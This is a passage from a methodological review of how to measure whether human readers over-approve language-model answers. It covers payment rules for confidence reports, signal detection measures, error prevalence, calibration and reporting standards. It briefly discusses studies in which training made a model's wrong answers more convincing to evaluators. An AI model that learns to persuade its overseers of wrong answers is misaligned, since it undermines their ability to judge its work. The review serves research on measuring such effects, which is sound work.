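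The confidence figures can still show a difference between models, because the same payment rule applied to both. After the model was trained, readers of the stories marked more wrong answers as right with 100% confidence. Programmers who marked wrong answers as right mostly reported 75% confidence, even though 100% would have paid more on average. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs, which would mean they were not only trying to maximize their payment.

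Participants in Wen and colleagues' study might have started to claim certainty more often with practice. In *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, Nelson and Bessler (1989) had people make repeated forecasts under an improper rule. People exploited the rule over many rounds, but sometimes failed to do so at first. An experimenter who uses payments like those of Wen and colleagues could check whether participants claim certainty more often as the session goes on, and could mix both models' outputs throughout so that any such change affects them equally.

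### Paying in chances of a prize

Even under a proper rule, readers who dislike risk can misreport their confidence. Suppose an experimenter pays $10 minus ten times the quadratic penalty, and a reader believes an answer has an 80% chance of being right. Reporting 80% earns $9.60 if the answer is right and $3.60 if it is wrong. Reporting 70% earns $9.10 if it is right and $5.10 if it is wrong. Reporting 70% earns 10 cents less on average, but a reader who dislikes risk may prefer it because it pays more if the answer is wrong.

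Many people would accept that trade. If the reader's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, for example, the reader does best by reporting about 74% confidence. The experimenter would then mistake the reader's caution about money for doubt about the text.

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, proposed paying in chances of a fixed prize instead of in money. Under their binarized scoring rule, the experimenter works out the quadratic penalty and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The reader wins the prize if the penalty is below that number. The chance of winning is therefore

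- 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the answer is right
- 1 − *r*² if the answer is wrong.

A reader either wins the prize or doesn't, so cautious and risk-seeking readers both want the highest chance of winning. That chance is 1 minus the expected quadratic penalty, and it is highest when readers report their actual confidence. A reader who is 80% confident has an 84% chance of winning by reporting 80%, 83% by reporting 70% and 80% by reporting 60%.

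In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) tested the binarized rule on events with known probabilities. Each participant used both this rule and the quadratic rule paid in money, and reports were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule. In *Replication*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) gave each participant only one of the rules and also found the binarized rule more accurate. Risk-averse people distorted their reports under the quadratic rule, as the theory predicts.

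The binarized rule assumes that the reader has no other stake in whether the answer is right. A reader who will earn a separate bonus if an answer is right might report low confidence in it to have a better chance of winning something if it is wrong. Experimenters can avoid this by paying for either the verdict or the confidence report, chosen at random afterwards.

### When people know how the rule pays

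Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule makes people report honestly. They told students the chance that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to report the chance of red. The correct answer was on the screen, so any other number was a false report. Each session had ten rounds, and the prize was $8.

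All the students learned that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chance of winning with each urn whenever they moved the slider. Another group saw this too and had a calculator that worked out the overall chance. Others had only a description of the rule in words, or no details of it. Each group had 59 or 60 people.

| What students knew about the rule | False reports when the chance was 50% | False reports at other chances | Reports that moved towards 50%, at other chances |
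|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description in words | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| No details | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Students who knew exactly how the rule set their chance of winning were much less honest than those who knew only that honesty was best. This is partly because of the numbers they saw on the screen. When the chance that the urn is red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% instead lowers the chance of winning by 5 points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. Someone who doesn't weigh these changes by how likely each urn is could easily think 70% is the better report. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance of winning with either urn, and some students said they chose it for that reason.

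The calculator reduced false reports, so part of the problem was that students did not combine the chances correctly. But false reports were still far more common than when students were given no details. Some students may have preferred similar chances of winning with both urns, and under this rule, acting on that preference lowers the overall chance of winning only slightly.

Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, Danz and colleagues showed 162 people the pairs of winning chances without asking for any belief. When the first chance in each pair had a 20% probability of counting, 50.6% of people chose a more even pair than the one that gave them the best overall chance. In the second, students began with no details but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Giving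 this feedback can therefore undo the benefit of hiding the details.

The distortion also appeared when students had to think about their answer, as they would when judging a language model's output, rather than report a number already on the screen. Danz and colleagues asked them to work out beliefs from coloured balls drawn from the urn. When the correct belief was well away from both 50% and certainty, 11.6% of reports were exactly 50% if students knew the details of the scoring rule, compared with 2.9% if they did not.

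Telling participants the details of the scoring rule can also change the result of a comparison between groups. Danz and colleagues had 142 students compete at adding numbers and report how likely they were to have come first out of four. Among students who performed equally well, men were 15 points more confident than women when nobody knew the details, but 4 points more confident when everybody did. The 4-point gap was not statistically significant. This evidence is weaker than the urn results because the 11-point difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of about 15 points.

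Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards 50%. This makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but doesn't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

These experiments are not evidence against paying for accuracy, because even the students with no details could win $8 and knew that honesty gave them the best chance. To find out whether payment helps, an experimenter has to include people whose pay doesn't depend on what they report.

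### Paid and unpaid questions online

Burdea and Woon compared three payment methods in their online study. They paid 155 people a flat 20 cents for each part of the task. Another 158 used the binarized rule with a prize of 40 cents, explained in words without tables of chances. The remaining 157 used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) method with the same prize.

Under the BDM method, a person reports how likely they think a statement is to be true, from 0 to 100%, and the computer draws a number in the same range. If the report is at least as high as the draw, the person bets on the statement and wins a prize if it is true. Otherwise, they enter a lottery for the same prize, with the drawn number as their percentage chance of winning. Someone who believes 70% but reports 50% would get a 60% lottery if the computer drew 60, although they think betting on the statement would give them a 70%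 chance. Reporting too high a number can similarly leave them with a bet worse than the lottery.

People rated the BDM method hardest to understand, at 3.60 out of 5 for difficulty, compared with 2.96 for the binarized rule and 2.43 for the flat fee. On questions about events with known chances, such as die rolls, average accuracy did not differ between the three groups. But the study was only large enough to detect differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

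Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared two paid methods, the binarized rule and the BDM method, with plain, unpaid questions about known chances, and found that payment harmed accuracy. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than the unpaid questions, and the BDM method reduced accuracy by a smaller amount. Both paid methods also took more time and effort.

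People who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under the BDM method. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research centre that published the study, reports that the binarized rule did poorly at every skill level. Experimenters therefore can't count on more numerate readers to make the binarized rule work well.

Payment may still be worthwhile. In Burdea and Woon's study, both paid methods made less-educated people more accurate about known chances. People also gave fewer answers of exactly 50% to trivia questions when they were paid for accuracy, especially under the binarized rule. Burdea and Woon suggest that payment encourages people to form a belief instead of choosing 50% out of laziness. However, the students in Danz and colleagues' experiment gave 50% as their answer more often when they knew the details of the same rule. An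 answer of 50% alone doesn't show whether someone is uncertain, made little effort or is hedging a bet.

Wilson (2024), in *Costly Beliefs in Elicitation*, argues that strong incentives matter most when people have to work to form an accurate belief. Wilson also helped find the problem with the binarized rule, so the two positions are compatible. Experiments with known chances, such as dice and urns, are useful for detecting distortion but give people little to work out. Someone who has to check a long answer against its sources may need an incentive to make the effort, and these experiments may miss that benefit.

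The quadratic and binarized rules give readers little reason to be precise, because a ten-point misreport lowers the chance of winning by only one point. Danz and colleagues suggest asking simpler questions with clearer incentives, such as whether a belief is above a certain level. For example, an experimenter could let readers choose between a prize if the model's answer is right and a 75% chance of the same prize. A reader who is 95% sure the answer is right would lower their chance of winning by 20 points if they chose the 75% chance. Under the binarized rule, reporting 75% instead of 95% would lower it by only 4 points. The experimenter would not learn the reader's exact belief, but could count how often readers were more than 75% sure of a wrong answer.

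### How payment changes the measured gap

Suppose readers believe on average that a model's answers have an 80% chance of being right, but only 60% are right. Their confidence is 20 points too high. Danz and colleagues estimated that students who knew the binarized rule's exact payments moved their reports about 29% of the way towards 50% when the true chance was 20% or 80%. If readers did the same, they would report 71% on average, and the measured gap would shrink to 11 points. If the payments rewarded certainty and every reader took full advantage, they would all report 100%, and the gap would grow to 40 points.

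These distortions also affect comparisons between models. Suppose a stage of training raises readers' true confidence in wrong answers from 70% to 80%. The students' pull towards 50% was weaker at 30% and 70%, at about 15%, so the same behaviour would turn the 70% and 80% into about 67% and 71%. The experimenter would see an increase of about 4 percentage points instead of 10. With payments that reward certainty, these readers would report 100% both times, and the increase would disappear. But a small rise in a reader's belief, from 45% to 55%, would move the report from 0% to 100%.

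Hedging partway towards 50% doesn't change a reader's verdict, because someone who reports 67% instead of 70% still accepts the answer. But if payments encourage readers to hedge by reporting exactly 50%, and the experimenter counts those reports as refusals, as Wen and colleagues did, measured approval and the false positive rate will both be lower.

The AUC, which measures how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones, depends only on the order of their confidence reports, so it would not change if every report moved the same fraction of the way towards 50%. But people hedge by different amounts, so pooling their reports can make them look worse at telling right from wrong than they are. Payments that reward certainty can also lower the AUC, because a reader who reports 100% for every accepted answer no longer shows which of them they doubted.

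An experimenter can check for these distortions by adding a few questions about events with known chances, as Burdea and Woon did with dice. If readers report 70% for an event that they know has an 80% chance, their reported confidence in the model's answers is probably too low as well. Correcting the reports afterwards is much harder. Danz and colleagues tried and failed to recover the gender gap in confidence from the reports of students who knew the payment details.

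## What the size of a gap means

Even if readers report their confidence honestly, the size of a gap depends on how many of the answers they see are right, so the same people, judging the same way, can produce a large gap, a negative one or none.

### The same readers, different answers

Let *c* be the share of answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that readers accept, and *f* the false positive rate. Then

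approval − output correctness = (1 − *c*)*f* − *c*(1 − *h*)

reader accuracy = *ch* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)

The table shows what happens when readers always accept 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones.

| Share of answers that are right | Approval | Gap | Reader accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.5% | −7.5 points | 80.5% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 0 points | 76.0% |
| 50% | 72.5% | +22.5 points | 62.5% |
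| 0% | 60.0% | +60 points | 40.0% |

These readers would show a very large gap if they saw only wrong answers, but would seem slightly too strict if they judged a model that is right 90% of the time. Experiments that fix correctness at about 50%, to get enough wrong answers, will usually report a larger gap than the same readers would show with a more accurate model.

The share of right answers also affects how often a rejection is correct. When half of the answers are right, 73% of the answers these readers reject are wrong, but when 90% are right, only 23% of the rejected answers are wrong. Programs that look for invented references have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested such programs and estimated that, if 2% of references were invented, only about 16% of those flagged by the best independent program would be invented. The ranking of the programs hardly changed as the share of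 invented references varied from 1% to 5%, so a comparison between programs can still apply at a different share even when the individual figures do not.

### When models make fewer errors

The table is based on the assumption that readers' habits stay the same as errors become rarer, but research on visual search suggests they may change. In these experiments, people look for a target in a picture, much as a security officer looks for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people found 58% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did. False alarms also fell, from 2% of the pictures without a target to 0.4%.

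If readers accepted 42% of wrong answers from a model that is wrong half the time and 60% from one that is wrong a tenth of the time, the gap would shrink from 20 points to about 6. A developer who looked only at the gap would think readers had become better judges, even though they were catching a smaller share of the errors. Readers would still be better off with the more accurate model, because they would accept about 6 wrong answers per 100 answers instead of 21.

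Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not detectably change. This shift in reluctance was larger when people learned after each picture whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to show larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high.

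Experts show the effect too. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when such cells were rare, though the shift was smaller among the professionals. Without feedback, neither group changed much.

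The effect may be weaker for chatbot users, because checking an argument is quite different from searching a picture and they rarely find out straight away whether an answer was right. The effect of feedback probably also depends on the error rate. Shaw and Nave gave people feedback about a chatbot that was wrong half the time, so they had reason to be suspicious. If the chatbot were wrong 2% of the time, the same feedback might lead people to stop looking for errors.

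The cost-benefit account also implies that checking is less worthwhile when errors are rare. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. So a false positive rate measured with a weak model may not hold for a stronger one.

### Leniency and discrimination

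Readers may accept more wrong answers because they have become more willing to accept everything, or because they have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who look for errors in AI outputs.

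The theory assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, so some wrong answers look better than some right ones. The reader accepts every answer that clears a certain bar. Discrimination is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, and its usual measure is d-prime:

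d′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reader who guesses has a d′ of 0. The position of the bar, called the criterion, is −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]. It is negative when readers lean towards accepting answers and positive when they lean towards rejecting them.

The table compares two ways in which the false positive rate could rise from 60% to 76%, with half of the answers right.

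| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Reader accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | 62.5% | +22.5 points |
| Greater leniency | 93% | 76% | 0.77 | 58.5% | +34.5 points |
| Lost discrimination | 85% | 76% | 0.33 | 54.5% | +30.5 points |

When readers become more lenient, the criterion moves from −0.64 to −1.09 but d′ hardly changes. The gap is larger than when readers lose discrimination, even though their judgments are more accurate. The false positive rate alone can't distinguish the two cases, so an experimenter also has to report how many right answers readers accepted.

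Leniency alone can't explain Wen and colleagues' results. If the programmers had only become more lenient, they would also have accepted more correct programs, but their acceptance of correct programs apparently hardly rose. If it stayed the same, the rise in false positives implies that d′ fell by about 0.5. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, readers apparently accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones, which a change in leniency alone can't produce. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so these inferences assume that the wrong answers to those questions resemble the other wrong answers.

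A new style can do harm even if d′ stays the same. If it makes every answer sound more convincing, right or wrong, readers will accept more of both, just as they would if they had lowered their standard for accepting answers. When an experimenter mixes two models' answers and hides which model wrote each one, readers can't easily apply a different standard to each model, so the text is the more likely cause of a difference in acceptance rates.

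Gaps of the same size can also come from readers who differ greatly in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw the model's reasoning accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges with a single human adviser accepted about 88% and 40%. Half of the answers were right in both studies, so both gaps were about 14 points, but d′ was about 0.6 for the first group and 1.4 for the second.

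*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. People initially disagreed with it in about a third of cases. In those cases, they then adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a criterion of about 0.6. The positive criterion means people were reluctant to take advice.

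The size of the gap here depends on which cases the experimenter counts. When people and the AI disagreed, the AI was right about 62% of the time, but people adopted its answer only 29% of the time, a gap of −33 points. If people always kept their answers when they already agreed with the AI, their final answers matched the AI's in about 76% of all cases, almost exactly the share the AI got right. An experimenter who looked only at the total would find almost no gap and miss how poorly people handled disagreements.

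### What models know and what readers think they know

Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, taken from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers or to its answer being true. Participants never saw these probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people read the model's ordinary explanations and judged 40 answers each.

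| | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in calibration error the calibration gap, and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. Both show how much of the information in the model's confidence fails to reach the reader, which is not the same as approval minus correctness. A reader who received all of that information would still make mistakes, because the AUC of models' own confidence was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in the research that Yona and colleagues reviewed.

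The calibration gap for GPT-4o mini is only 0.024, even though its readers were much more overconfident about its answers than the model was. On a measure that counts only overconfidence, the readers scored 0.084 and the model 0.008. The calibration gap is narrower because the model was somewhat underconfident, which raises its calibration error as much as overconfidence would.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one had 24 to 34. Longer explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

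Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if a model used them only when its own confidence was low. From the judgements they had collected, they kept those in which the wording matched the model's confidence. Readers' AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and calibration error fell for all three models. The researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence to get good results on the same data, which probably makes the method look better than it is, but the improvement did not depend on one exact choice of boundaries.

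Better judgements of the model did not lead to better answers, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better one. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's option 82% of the time across both experiments. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

The choice of questions also affected these results. To include answers at every level of model confidence, Steyvers and colleagues selected more hard questions than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o mini got 85% of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 they used. If readers gave its answers an average confidence of 75% in both sets, they would be 12 points overconfident on the selected questions and 10 points underconfident on the full set.

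### Turning confidence and ratings into approval

When readers report their confidence, the experimenter has to decide how much confidence counts as approval. In the next example, 60 of 100 answers are right, and readers choose one of five confidence levels.

| Confidence that the answer is right | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 6 |
| 75% | 20 | 12 |
| 50% | 10 | 8 |
| 25% | 7 | 9 |
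| 0% | 3 | 5 |

Wen and colleagues counted only confidence above 50% as approval, which gives a false positive rate of 45% and a gap of −2 points. If 50% also counts, the false positive rate is 65% and the gap is +16 points. If only complete certainty counts, the rate is 15% and the gap is −34 points. The readers are the same in all three cases, and d′ stays between 0.56 and 0.61. Publishing the whole table would let others apply the cut-off they prefer.

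*EduPanel* (2026) shows that the answer also depends on which response the experimenter counts. Experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. When an agreement score of 2 or less counted as disagreement, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a correct AI rating (17%), so an experimenter who looked only at revisions might conclude that the experts couldn't tell wrong ratings from correct ones. The choice of planted errors also matters, because larger errors were easier to catch. Experts noticed 55% of ratings that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

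Ratings of quality are also not on the same scale as accuracy. A rating of 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 is 80% of the maximum but 75% of the way from the lowest rating to the highest. If reader accuracy is 70%, the gap is 10 points by the first calculation and 5 by the second, and neither figure means much.

People also use the same scale differently. Higham recalls in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) moving from Canada, where essays averaged about 70%, to Britain, where they averaged nearer 62%. Higham's first British marks were too high, and correcting them did not involve changing any opinion about which essays were good.

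People's habits in using a rating scale can distort even the difference between their ratings of true and false texts. Higham and colleagues calculated how people with the same ability to tell true news from fake would rate it on a seven-point scale. If they used the whole scale, true stories would score 0.997 points higher than fake ones. If they mostly chose 1 or 7, the difference would be 2.180 points. The AUC varied by only 0.019 across the patterns of scale use tested, so Higham and colleagues recommend it instead of the difference in ratings.

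The AUC works less well when readers give only yes-or-no verdicts. It then equals (1 + *h* − *f*) ÷ 2. In the earlier example of greater leniency, it would fall from 0.625 to 0.585 even though d′ hardly changed. Asking readers for several levels of confidence avoids most of this problem.

### Unreliable ratings, few answers and hidden individuals

Some experimenters report the correlation between approval and accuracy instead of a difference. Random variation in either measure weakens it:

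observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of approval × reliability of accuracy)

Reliability is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same thing. If the true correlation between readers' ratings and their accuracy is 0.6, and the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.4 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.27. Ratings could seem only weakly related to accuracy just because both measures are noisy. Noise is less of a problem for a gap between two averages, because it does not consistently raise or lower an average.

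In Wen and colleagues' programming task, readers' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another and 0.49 with the answer key. The average verdict of many readers would have a correlation of about 0.62 with the key (0.49 divided by the square root of 0.63). That average would still contain errors, because averaging doesn't remove mistakes that readers share.

A study with many readers can still be imprecise if it has few wrong answers. Suppose 50 people each judge the same 20 wrong answers and accept 60% of them. Treating the 1,000 verdicts as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 points. But some wrong answers are much more convincing than others. If their acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the choice of answers alone gives a margin of about 11 points, which recruiting more readers would not reduce.

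Averages can also hide opposite kinds of reader. If half of the readers accept every answer and the other half reject every answer, approval is 50%. If the model is also right half the time, the gap is zero, even though no reader has judged any of the answers. Wen and colleagues checked for a related problem by counting how many individual readers became less accurate. Steyvers and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each person, but had too few judgements per person to do the same for calibration error. Their calibration figures could therefore hide overconfident and underconfident readers whose errors partly cancel out.

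d′ is hard to calculate for each person when they judge few answers, because the formula has no value for an acceptance rate of 0% or 100%. Caruso and colleagues used a standard correction. If someone accepts all of *N* right answers, the experimenter enters 1 − 1/(2*N*) instead of 100%, so accepting 10 out of 10 counts as 95%.

### Figures that make gaps comparable

Studies often leave out the figures that others need. Caruso and colleagues found about 140 comparisons that met their criteria but could use fewer than half, because the rest did not report enough data. To let others compare its gap with theirs, a study of readers should report:

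- how many different outputs readers judged, what share were right, and how the experimenter chose them
- the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs separately, with the number of verdicts behind each
- the exact question that measured approval, the number of responses at each level, and any cut-off
- d′ or the AUC, with the method of calculation
- whether readers knew how often the model was right, and whether they received feedback
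- a margin of error that allows for the choice of both readers and outputs, along with the agreement between readers and the spread of their individual results.

Anyone who has separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers can recalculate the gap for a different share of right answers. If 90% of the answers were right, the gap would be about −17 points for Palod and colleagues' readers who saw the model's reasoning, and about −7 for Michael and colleagues' judges. Both gaps were about +14 in the original experiments. The recalculation assumes that the two acceptance rates would each stay the same when errors are rarer. An experimenter can test that assumption by randomly assigning similar readers to sets with different shares of wrong answers and including some of the same wrong answers in every set.
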